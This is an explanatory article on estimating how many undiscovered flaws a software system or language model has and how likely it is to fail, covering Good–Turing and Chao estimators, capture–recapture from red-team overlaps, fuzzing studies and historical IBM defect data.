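# Counting a Model's Remaining Flaws and Estimating Its Remaining Probability of Failure

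## What is the difference between the number of remaining flaws and the remaining failure probability?

No test campaign covers everything that people will later do with a piece of software or an AI model, so some defects remain when people use it. Whoever decides whether to release the system would like to measure what is left, either as the number of defects nobody has found yet or as the probability that the system will fail the next time someone uses it. Engineers have modelled software failure statistically since the early 1970s, as Lyu recounts in *Software Reliability Theory* (2002), and most of their vocabulary also applies to large language models.

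A model can have more remaining flaws than another and still have a lower remaining failure probability. Suppose model A has 3 undiscovered flaws, each triggered by one query in 10,000, and model B has 3,000, each triggered by one query in a billion. If both models answer a million queries a day, model A fails about 300 times a day (3 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000). Model B has a thousand times as many flaws but fails only about 3 times a day (3,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000).

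If every failure did the same harm, B would be the better model, and it stays better as long as a B failure is less than 100 times as bad as an A failure. Suppose A's failures are wrong dates in summaries, B's are instructions that get people hurt, and one B failure does 1,000 times the harm of one A failure. Counting an A failure as one unit of harm, A does 300 units of harm a day and B does 3,000, so B is worse by a factor of ten.

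A similar pair appears in Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk about self-driving vehicles. One imaginary car can encounter 100 kinds of dangerous surprise, each once in 100 million miles on average. Another can encounter 100,000 kinds, each once in 100 billion miles. Both cars meet a surprise every million miles on average, so their failure rates are equal although the counts differ a thousandfold. If each car is tested for a billion miles, the first meets each kind of surprise about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second meets only about 1% of its kinds, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Knowing the count as well as the failure rate therefore gives an idea of how much further testing would help.

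### The basic terms

A *flaw* is one distinct way in which a system can fail. Programmers usually call it a bug or fault, and security researchers call it a vulnerability. A *failure* is one occasion on which the system produces a bad output or action. Lyu similarly distinguishes a failure, which the user perceives, from a fault, which is its identified or hypothesised cause. One flaw can produce thousands of failures, or none if nobody ever sends an input that triggers it.

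Somebody also has to judge what counts as a bad output. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the verdict on it, because a checking procedure can miss real failures and flag acceptable answers.

The *input distribution*, which software engineers call the operational profile, describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. An input can be longer than a single prompt. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) treat a whole sequence of interactions, starting from a standard reset state, as one input. A conversation with a chatbot can be treated the same way.

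The same model can fail at different rates for different users because their input distributions differ. Zhao reports that OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another in an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Taking those scores at face value, a user who sends nine tasks of the easier kind for every harder one gets a wrong answer about 13% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the user gets a wrong answer about 41% of the time.

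The *trigger rate* of a flaw is the probability that one input drawn from the input distribution sets it off. To compute it, take each possible input, multiply how often that input occurs by the chance that it produces the failure, and add up the results:

$$t_i = \sum_x p(x)\, q_i(x)$$

*p(x)* is the frequency of input *x*, and *qᵢ(x)* is the chance that *x* sets off flaw *i*. In deterministic software *qᵢ(x)* is 0 or 1, so the trigger rate is the combined frequency of all inputs that set off the flaw. Bishop and Bloomfield define a defect's failure rate this way in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and not the next, and *qᵢ(x)* can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that a fixed prompt, sampled once, produces a specified bad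 output.

Very different flaws can have the same trigger rate. One of model A's flaws might be a single question that makes up one query in 10,000 and always gets a bad answer. Another might be a broad topic that makes up one query in 100 and gets a bad answer one time in 100. When an attacker chooses the inputs, the input distribution no longer matters, and the relevant quantity is the *discovery chance*, the probability that an attacker with a given budget finds a given flaw.

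Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why failure is a matter of probability even though a flaw is a fixed property of the program. A program that has failed on some input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault, but nobody knows when an input of that sort will next arrive. The randomness of a language model's output adds further uncertainty.

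*Severity* is the harm done by one failure of a given kind. The *expected harm* is the sum of each flaw's trigger rate times its severity, multiplied by the number of inputs. B was worse than A by this measure. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, a system can be reliable but unsafe, if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable, if it fails often but never badly. Frankl and colleagues leave consequences out of their analysis, but note that one could apply it separately to failures of each level of severity.

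### From trigger rates to a failure probability

The *remaining failure probability* is the probability that the next input in deployment causes a failure, given the flaws still present. Call it *P*. It is at most the sum of the trigger rates:

$$P \le \sum_i t_i$$

The two sides are equal when no input triggers two flaws. For example, a medical chatbot might sometimes invent a citation and sometimes give a wrong dose. An answer that does both is one failure, so it counts once toward *P*, but it counts toward the trigger rates of both flaws. Every other failure counts once on each side.

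The figure of 300 failures a day for model A holds only if there is no such overlap. If exactly the same queries triggered all three flaws, A would fail only 100 times a day, and fixing one or two of the flaws would not reduce that number. In general, *P* lies between the largest single trigger rate and the sum of all the trigger rates. For A that range is narrow, from one to three failures in 10,000 queries. For B it runs from one in a billion to three in a million, so overlap can matter a great deal when a model has many small flaws.

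Frankl and colleagues assume that no input triggers more than one flaw, and Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others. Both assumptions are simplifications even for ordinary programs. They seem less realistic for a language model, since one strange prompt can produce an answer that is wrong in several ways.

When the simple sum holds, the benefit of a repair is the trigger rate of the flaw it removes. In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much, so a team that reports more fixes may have helped its users less.

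For a single user, the chance of getting through a stretch of work without a failure may be more informative. If inputs arrive independently, that chance is (1 − *P*)ᴺ for *N* inputs. Assuming the flaws don't overlap, someone who sends 1,000 queries has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure with model A and a 99.7% chance with model B.

### Undiscovered flaws and half-fixed ones

The remaining failure probability has two parts. The first is the *unseen mass*, the probability that the next input triggers a flaw that testers have not yet found. Statisticians call this the missing mass and estimate it from test records with Good–Turing formulas. The second part comes from flaws that testers found but developers did not fully fix.

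Partly fixed flaws can easily account for most of the remaining failure probability. Suppose that testers of model A had also found a fourth flaw, triggered by one query in 1,000, and that the developers' patch prevented 90% of its failures. The flaw would still cause a failure in one query in 10,000, as high a rate as that of any undiscovered flaw. Model A would then fail about 400 times a day, but its number of undiscovered flaws would still be 3.

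A repair may be incomplete because a debugger who knows which category of test produced a failure fixes only the part of the problem in that category, as Frankl and colleagues describe. In machine learning, developers often try to fix behaviour by training on more examples, which might not work. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that bad habits are hard to remove from systems trained end to end, from sensor data straight to driving behaviour, but presents this as speculation.

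A repair can also add a flaw. Littlewood regards this as the most serious objection to extrapolating from past repairs when the software is safety-critical, because the record before the last fix puts no limit on the damage that fix may have done. Littlewood's cautious alternative is to treat the program after each fix as a new program and count only the failure-free running since that fix.

### Splitting and merging flaws

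The flaws in models A and B came ready-counted. In practice, somebody has to decide where one flaw ends and the next begins.

Suppose a model gives dangerous doses for children on one query in 10,000. One tester logs this as a single flaw. Another notices that the errors are spread equally across five drugs and logs five flaws, each with a trigger rate of one in 50,000. The total failure probability is one in 10,000 under either count, because the same queries go wrong. If some queries name two of the drugs and the model gets both doses wrong, the five trigger rates will add up to more than one in 10,000, but the failure probability will still be one in 10,000.

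Frankl and colleagues doubt that a program has a definite number of faults. They imagine a debugging team that tests and repairs a program until nothing more fails, then treats its list of changes as the list of faults. A second team with the same program might produce a different list. A clever programmer can also find a single change that repairs what another programmer sees as two faults needing two repairs. Frankl and colleagues prefer to speak of failures, which are well defined, and of a *failure region*, the set of failing inputs that a given change fixes.

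Security researchers need a shared name for each vulnerability, so they have to count vulnerabilities, and they do it by convention. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that add entries to the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities should give separate numbers to problems that are "independently fixable" and a single number when they are unsure. They may merge or split entries later. If a fix leaves some weakness behind, they may treat the remainder as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old number, so the same leftover problem may or may not raise the official count. It is hard to see how the "independently fixable" test would apply to a language model, because a round of retraining changes behaviour on many inputs at once.

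A count therefore needs a stated rule, and two counts are comparable only if the same rule produced both. Failure probabilities also depend on conventions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a measured harm rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. But once the input distribution and the definition of a failure are fixed, relabelling the flaws cannot change the probability, although it can still multiply the count by five.

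Agreeing on what counts as the same flaw matters most when two groups compare the flaws they found. In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately try to make a system behave badly, traditionally to learn its weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that red-teaming is increasingly used to report how often attacks succeed. If two independent teams return nearly the same list, there are probably few flaws left of the kind they can find, while two lists with little in common suggest many more. Capture–recapture formulas use this overlap to estimate the number of flaws.

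Repeated runs of one automated search can differ a good deal. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the researchers ran AI searches for software vulnerabilities twice and matched the finds by a single procedure. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the combined finds turned up in both runs. An average run recovered roughly 68% to 91% of the combined finds, so a single run missed some vulnerabilities. The overlap alone doesn't show how often anyone using the software would run into the missed ones.

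## Can the same test records estimate both?

One test record can give both estimates if it shows how many inputs the testers sent and how many times each flaw appeared. Lists of flaws from two red teams, without those counts, are enough to estimate the number of remaining flaws but not the probability of failure.

### Two teams and the overlap between their lists

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model, another team working separately finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the other team's 15 flaws, or two-thirds. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the flaws in the model, the first team probably found about two-thirds of everything there is to find. Its 20 flaws are then two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 30:

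$$\text{total flaws} \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. Ecologists call this method the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and check what fraction of a later catch is marked. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes how software engineers borrowed the method to estimate how many faults a group of independent inspectors has missed.

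The estimate can be badly wrong if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 10 obvious flaws, which any team finds, and 90 obscure ones. Besides the obvious flaws, one team finds 10 obscure ones at random and the other finds 5. There is a 55% chance that the teams have no obscure flaw in common. In that case, they have found 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, as before. The formula again estimates that 5 flaws remain, but the true number is 75. The problem is worse when attackers do the searching.

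Even with a correct count, we would not know how often the 5 remaining flaws are triggered. The teams could have submitted the same two lists whether those flaws are as common as model A's (one query in 10,000) or as rare as model B's (one in a billion). Flaws that both teams missed are not necessarily rare, since users may regularly run into flaws that red-teamers seldom encounter.

### Two estimates from one record

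Suppose that testers draw *N* inputs at random from the input distribution, check every output and match each failure to a flaw. Let *f₁* be the number of flaws found exactly once (singletons) and *f₂* the number found exactly twice (doubletons). Flaws found dozens of times help little in estimating what is missing, because testers would be unlikely to miss a flaw that common. Both estimates therefore use only the flaws found once or twice.

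For the count, the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound in 1984:

$$\text{unseen flaws} \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The formula can be derived by assuming that all flaws have the same trigger rate, so that each turns up λ times in *N* inputs on average. By the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the numbers of flaws that turn up zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the number of unseen flaws. When trigger rates differ, the formula gives too low a number on average, because many unseen flaws are rarer than the singletons. Böhme (2018) notes in *STADS* that Chao's figure is a fair estimate if the unseen flaws and the singletons are about equally rare, and otherwise only a minimum.

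The estimate of the unseen mass is even simpler:

$$\text{unseen mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Alan Turing devised what is now usually called the Good–Turing estimator while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

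A common modern justification is to leave out each of the *N* inputs in turn and check whether it triggered a flaw that none of the others did. Such a flaw is a singleton, so if each singleton came from a different input, this is true of *f₁* of the *N* inputs. The next input should therefore have about an *f₁*/*N* chance of triggering something new. Strictly, this estimates the unseen mass after *N* − 1 inputs rather than *N*, so it is very slightly too high on average.

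With *f₁* = 4 and *f₂* = 2, Chao's formula gives 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen flaws. The answer is the same whether the testers sent 10,000 or 1,000,000 inputs, because *N* does not appear in the formula. (The exact version has a factor of (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is practically 1 here.) The Good–Turing estimate is 4 in 10,000 for the short test and 4 in 1,000,000 for the long one. If the model answers a million queries a day, unseen flaws would cause about 400 failures a day by the first estimate and about 4 by the second.

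### What the record has to contain

*N* has to include the inputs that did not fail. Suppose the 10,000 inputs produced 40 failures. Dividing *f₁* by 40 gives 10%, which is the probability that the next *failure* will come from an unseen flaw. Only 40 in 10,000 inputs fail, so the probability that the next *input* triggers an unseen flaw is 10% of 40 in 10,000, or 4 in 10,000. Using 10% as a user's risk would overstate that risk by a factor of 250.

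It is easy to mistake a share of encounters for a share of users. To estimate the fraction of users who will meet an undiscovered defect, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas divide the number of singletons by the number of reported encounters with defects. They test the method on an imaginary product with 20 defects, each of which accounts for one-twentieth of the encounters, so every simulated user meets a defect. In a real product most users would meet none, and the formula would give a share of encounters unless the developer also counted those users.

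Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas are right that the record must preserve repeats. They point out that public bug archives are unsuitable because people usually file a defect only once, however many users it affects. A red team that logs each flaw only once has the same problem. Every flaw then looks like a singleton, and neither formula gives a sensible estimate.

Both estimates also depend on how testers divide failures into flaws, but the estimated number of unseen flaws is more sensitive to this choice. If a tester decides that one of the two doubletons is really two separate flaws, *f₁* rises from 4 to 6 and *f₂* falls from 2 to 1. The estimated unseen mass then rises from 4 to 6 in 10,000, while the estimated number of unseen flaws rises from 4 to 18. A finer division doesn't change the total probability of failure, but more future failures will count as new.

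### Why only the unseen mass has an upper limit

Testers can't use a test record to put an upper limit on the number of unseen flaws without assuming something about how rare flaws can be. Suppose a model had a million extra flaws, each with a trigger rate of one in a million billion. Their combined trigger rate would be at most one in a billion, so a test of 10,000 inputs would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of triggering any of them. The extra flaws would almost certainly leave the test record unchanged, and they would add at most one in a billion to the unseen mass.

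A large unseen mass, however, would be easy to detect. The unseen mass can only shrink during a test, because each discovery moves a flaw from the unseen group to the seen one. If it were still 5% after 10,000 inputs, it would have been at least 5% throughout, and the testers would have found about 500 flaws or more. If they found only ten, we can rule out an unseen mass of 5%. The same argument, calculated with the binomial distribution, puts the unseen mass below 17 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

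The best-known general guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate is much weaker in this case. David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved it in 2003, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate it. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gap between the estimate and the true unseen mass is no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05. With 10,000 inputs, the allowed error is about 0.051, which is 127 times the estimate of 0.0004. A developer relying on this guarantee could say only that unseen flaws affect no more than about 5% of queries. With a million inputs and the same four singletons, the allowed error falls to about 0.005, but the estimate falls faster, so the error is nearly 1,300 times the estimate. The testers would need about 160 million inputs to reduce the error to 0.0004.

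The guarantee is this loose because it has to hold for any distribution, including one in which half of all inputs produce something new, so it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Chang and colleagues discuss a more recent guarantee by Stefano Favaro and Zacharie Naulet that does better with large samples. They also give an approximate interval that extends 1.96 × √(*f₁* + 2*f₂*)/*N* on either side of the estimate. This interval is derived from how the estimate behaves in very large samples, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a given test. But in their simulations, a version that switches to another formula when there are very few singletons and doubletons generally performed well.

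The table compares 95% upper confidence limits on the unseen mass for a test that found ten flaws, with *f₁* = 4 and *f₂* = 2.

| Method | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate, for comparison | 4 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
| Approximate interval | 9.5 in 10,000 | 9.5 in a million |
| Argument from the ten flaws found | 17 in 10,000 | 17 in a million |
| Favaro and Naulet | about 230 in 10,000 | about 265 in a million |
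| McAllester and Ortiz | about 510 in 10,000 | about 5,070 in a million |

All these limits apply to the absolute error, not to the error as a percentage of the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no formula can guarantee an arbitrarily small percentage error for every distribution, however large the sample. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample, although the unseen mass is 40% larger under one than under the other. Any formula gives the same estimate for the same sample, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two.

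Rough estimates can still be useful despite this result. The proof shows only that such a confusing sample has at least a 2 in 10,000 chance of occurring, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best figure. They also cite earlier work in which Good–Turing's percentage error shrinks as the sample grows, for distributions with a long tail of rarer and rarer outcomes. If a model's flaws follow that pattern, large samples should give good estimates, but nobody can confirm the pattern for flaws that have never turned up.

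*f₁*/*N* can also fall below the true unseen mass, so it isn't a reliable upper limit. The conservative upper bound that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe holds only for its average over many samples. In their simulation with 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.081 and the true unseen mass averaged 0.077, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. If a test produces no failures, *f₁*/*N* is zero even though the model could still fail, so tests without failures need a separate calculation.

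### When few flaws turn up only once

With four singletons, one more or one fewer changes the estimated unseen mass by a quarter. Chao's estimate of the number of unseen flaws is less stable. If one of the two doubletons had turned up a third time, *f₂* would be 1 and the estimate would double from 4 to 8. If both had, *f₂* would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. For that case, Böhme substitutes *f₁*(*f₁* − 1)/2, which comes to 6.

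*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) addresses this problem for small samples. Its method shrinks the Good–Turing estimate towards 50%, and does so more strongly when singletons make up more of the probability seen so far, because an estimate based on a few chance events should be less extreme.

Their worked example uses a language model that answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. The answers had six different meanings. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, two other countries twice each, and three countries once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer names something new is therefore 3/15, or 20%. The researchers set the true chance at 21%, made up of 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each. Their correction raises the estimate to 20.4%.

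In the same example, the Good–Turing estimate was off by one percentage point, but Chao's formula gives 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen meanings when there were 21. The formula gives only a lower bound, so the result was not wrong, but read as an estimate it would be too low by a factor of about nine. The example was artificial, since the researchers chose the true probabilities.

Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 360 experiments on artificial distributions and on word counts from Shakespeare and Google's text collection. On the artificial distributions, their correction estimated the unseen mass about as well as plain Good–Turing. The correction would make little difference for rare failures. With the settings they used, it would raise an estimate of 4 in 10,000 to at most about 5 in 10,000, while the approximate interval for that estimate reaches 9.5 in 10,000. Collecting more data would therefore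 help more than correcting the formula.

### Use in software fuzzing

Software testers can collect very large samples with a *fuzzer*, a program that generates inputs and feeds them to another program to make it crash. Böhme proposed treating a fuzzer's output like an ecologist's survey of species in a rainforest. Crashes are too rare to count, so the "species" are usually paths, the routes an input can take through the code. If nothing has crashed yet, any input that causes a crash must take a path that testers have not seen. The probability of a new path is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a crash, provided the testing tools can detect the crash.

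In one run, Böhme tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had sent 124.8 million inputs. It had reached 95 paths exactly once (singletons) and 42 exactly twice (doubletons). The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reach a new path was 95 in 124.8 million, or one in 1.3 million. Chao's formula, applied to the same counts, gives about 107 unseen paths.

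Böhme let the fuzzer run for a week, so we can compare these estimates with what happened next. The fuzzer sent about 850 million more inputs. At a constant rate of one new path per 1.3 million inputs, it would have found about 650. It found about 300, which is plausible because the rate should fall as paths run out. But 300 is nearly three times Chao's estimate. Twelve hours into the run, the same formula had given about 1,430 unseen paths. Only about 450 turned up in the rest of the week, and by then the estimate of what was still missing had fallen to 16. The estimated count was much less steady than the estimated probability. This may be partly because the fuzzer changes how it generates inputs as it learns, which neither formula allows for.

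Counting pieces of code instead of whole paths creates a further problem. One input can run hundreds of pieces of code for the first time, because reaching one piece leads automatically to the next. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program. After 99 inputs there are 4 singletons and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th input enters a long stretch of unexplored code and raises the number of singletons to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

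Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one singleton and divide that number by *N*. In the example, 3 of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the old estimate's. Testers who stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen threshold would waste a seventh as much time with the corrected estimate as with the old one. With the database program SQLite, for example, the actual chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and the old one after almost six hours.

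The same correction makes sense for language models because one bad answer may contain several new kinds of error. If three of the four singletons in 10,000 inputs came from a single answer, only two inputs would have produced singletons, and the estimated unseen mass would be 2 in 10,000 instead of 4.

The corrected estimate is still a poor guide to the probability of a crash. Lee and Böhme also tested four programs in which a fuzzer could find bugs within a day. The corrected estimate's error was 38 to 348 times the measured risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the old estimate. Most new code is harmless, so the chance of reaching new code greatly overstates the chance of finding a bug. Developers who can recognise failures directly, and see enough of them, are better off counting flaws.

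Estimation remains difficult for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. One estimator designed for them was, on average, at least 100 times too low on each of the eight programs, which could lead a tester to stop far too early. Automated red-teaming that builds on its successful attacks also changes its sampling as it runs, so estimates for it seem to warrant the same caution.

### Whose inputs did the testers sample?

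The unseen mass depends on both the model and the input distribution, so a sample from one distribution gives no estimate for another. Böhme states that the fuzzing estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas add that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on how it generates inputs, not on how often people run into the bug.

Red teams do not sample from ordinary use either. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur does not conclude that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because checking that would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one.

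If a red team sends 10,000 prompts and finds four singletons, the estimate of 4 in 10,000 applies at most to the team's own next prompt. Ordinary users might be much less likely to trigger an unseen flaw, because few of them write elaborate attacks, or more likely, if they often ask about something the red team never tried, such as doses for children. Red-teamers also tend to vary their prompts on purpose. A tester who never tries the same thing twice will see most flaws only once, which raises *f₁* for reasons unrelated to the model.

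Estimating the probability of failure for users requires a random sample of what users do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend having trial versions of a product automatically report how many people each defect affects. That works well for crashes, which software can log automatically. A wrong dose in a fluent answer is harder to record, because a person or another model has to check the answer first.

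Repairs also change the distribution of failures. Some defects stay hidden because nobody can reach the faulty code until developers fix another defect that blocks it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden defects cannot affect more users than the defect that blocks them, and they present their estimate as valid only for the software as it stands. If the blocking defect is common, the hidden ones could still affect many users after the fix. Suppose a trial version crashes at the sign-in screen for 30% of users, and the estimated unseen mass is 4 in 10,000. Once developers fix the crash, those 30% will use parts of the program that may never have worked for them, and the old estimate does not cover the failures they find there.

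## In ordinary software, have flaw counts predicted failure rates?

Flaw counts have mostly not predicted failure rates in ordinary software. The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of the design errors that customers reported from 1975 to 1980 in nine of IBM's most widely used mainframe products. The most common flaws each caused a failure about once every 19 months of running time, and the rarest about once every 5,000 years.

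A flaw that causes one failure per 5,000 years of use, on average, can be detected much sooner when many customers run the program. If 10,000 customers each run it for a year, the flaw should cause about two failures. Adams estimated these failure rates with a statistical model of when failures occur, so they are approximate.

Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce Adams's figures, averaged here over the nine products:

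| Each flaw causes one failure every | Share of flaws | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A program with 1,000 flaws in these proportions would fail about 8.4 times per year of running time. Removing the 616 flaws that cause failures least often would leave 384 flaws and a rate of about 8.2 failures a year. Removing only the 14 flaws that cause failures most often would leave 986 flaws, but the program would fail 3.9 times a year, less than half as often as the one with 384.

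Mills, Dyer and Linger had already drawn this conclusion from Adams's data in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (1987). They write that halving the number of flaws would halve the failure rate if all flaws had similar failure rates. Both papers promote a development method that replaces debugging with mathematical proof, so their authors had a reason to stress how little debugging achieves, but readers can check the arithmetic from the table.

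### A third of the flaws, but under 1% of the failures

Later writers disagree about what the 33.4% in the first row refers to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, take it to mean a third of the flaws. Cobb and Mills label the column as percentages of failures but also describe it as a share of fixes. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes it as a third of customers' reports and infers that testing can find the flaws behind at most two-thirds of failures.

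We can tell from the table that the percentages count flaws, not failures. If they count flaws, dividing each one by the time between failures gives the relative number of failures from that row. Scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the last column, to the last digit. If the percentages counted failures, there would be no reason to do this division. The third is therefore a third of the flaws, and those flaws cause 0.8% of the failures.

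Ladkin's upper limit of two-thirds still holds, but for a different reason. Ladkin assumes that the best statistical testing can find flaws that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In Adams's data, only the flaws in the last two rows cause failures that often. They make up 1.4% of the flaws and cause about 54% of the failures. Most of the other failures come from moderately rare flaws, which each cause a failure every 16 to 158 years.

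In Adams's data, flaw counts predict failure rates better when we compare whole products before anyone repairs them. The nine products had very similar proportions of flaws that rarely cause failures, with the rarest class making up between 31% and 34% of the flaws in each. If all the proportions matched, a product with twice as many flaws would fail twice as often. But the flaws that cause failures most often, which matter most for the failure rate, ranged from 0.0% to 1.1% of the total. Repeating the calculation for each product gives an average failure rate per flaw about three times as high in the worst product as in the best. A prediction from the count alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of about three, even for products from the same company in the same years.

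### Why debugging brings diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly reliability improves when developers fix flaws as they appear. They applied a statistical model to failures from the testing of a command and control system, and estimated the mean time to the next failure at several points. These are four of their ten rows, with both times in the same units of execution time:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
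|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. If each failure led to one repair, each of the last 30 repairs lowered the failure rate, on average, by about a third as much as each of the previous 60.

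This happens because a flaw that causes a failure every week will probably turn up before one that causes a failure every year, so developers tend to fix it earlier. Once they have fixed the flaws that trigger often, they wait longer for each new failure, and each repair prevents fewer failures.

Suppose developers run the program with 1,000 flaws and fix each flaw perfectly the first time it causes a failure. A flaw that causes *r* failures a year has probability e^(−*rT*) of remaining undiscovered after *T* years of running time. After 10 years, the developers would have fixed about 46 flaws, and the failure rate would have fallen from 8.4 to 3.2 a year. After 100 years, they would have fixed about 191, and the rate would be 1.0 a year. The failure rate would have fallen by 88%, but the number of flaws by only 19%.

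Early repairs reduce the failure rate so much because failures lead developers to the flaws that cause them most often. In Adams's data, the average flaw causes 0.0084 failures a year, while the flaw behind a randomly chosen failure causes an average of 0.25, or 30 times as many. Cobb and Mills use this difference to argue for testing with realistic inputs instead of trying to cover every path through the code. They put the advantage at 21 times, but they didn't divide by the average for all flaws.

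Littlewood and Strigini caution that their table covers one program and one statistical model, but they report seeing the same pattern consistently in their own work. They also point out that most such models assume repairs are perfect or average out the effects of bad ones. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else, but in summarizing the study, Adams mentions only that fixes can introduce new errors. Adams also concluded that once a product had been in use for some hundreds of months, a typical customer would do better to fix most flaws only after they caused trouble than to install every fix in advance.

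### Do modules with many early flaws have more later?

Before release, developers know only about the flaws they have already found. It would help if the modules (separate units of code) with the most flaws in testing also had the most flaws in use. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) tested this on two releases of a major commercial telephone-switching system. One release supplied 140 modules and 1,669 flaws, and the other 246 modules and 3,646 flaws.

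In the first release, 93% of the flaws found before release were in modules where nobody found any afterwards, either in tests at the customer's site or in the first year of operation. In the second release, 77% were. Fenton and Neil (1999) conclude in *Software metrics* that the number of early flaws per line of code is "worse than nothing" as a guide to a module's quality.

That conclusion may be too strong. In the first release, 10% of the modules contained all the later flaws, so at least 90% of modules had none. If later flaws were unrelated to early ones, we would expect roughly 90% of the early flaws to be in those modules. The observed 93% is close to that, so it gives little reason to think that a high early count is a good sign.

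Fenton and Neil suggest that differences in testing explain the result. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on how much effort testers spent on each module, so a high count could mean either a bad module or a well-tested one. Suppose two modules start with 20 flaws each. Testers work hard on one and find 18, but barely test the other and find 4. The module with the higher count then has only 2 flaws left, while the other has 16. But if one module starts with 20 flaws and another with 40, and testers find half the flaws in each, the module with the higher count also has more flaws left.

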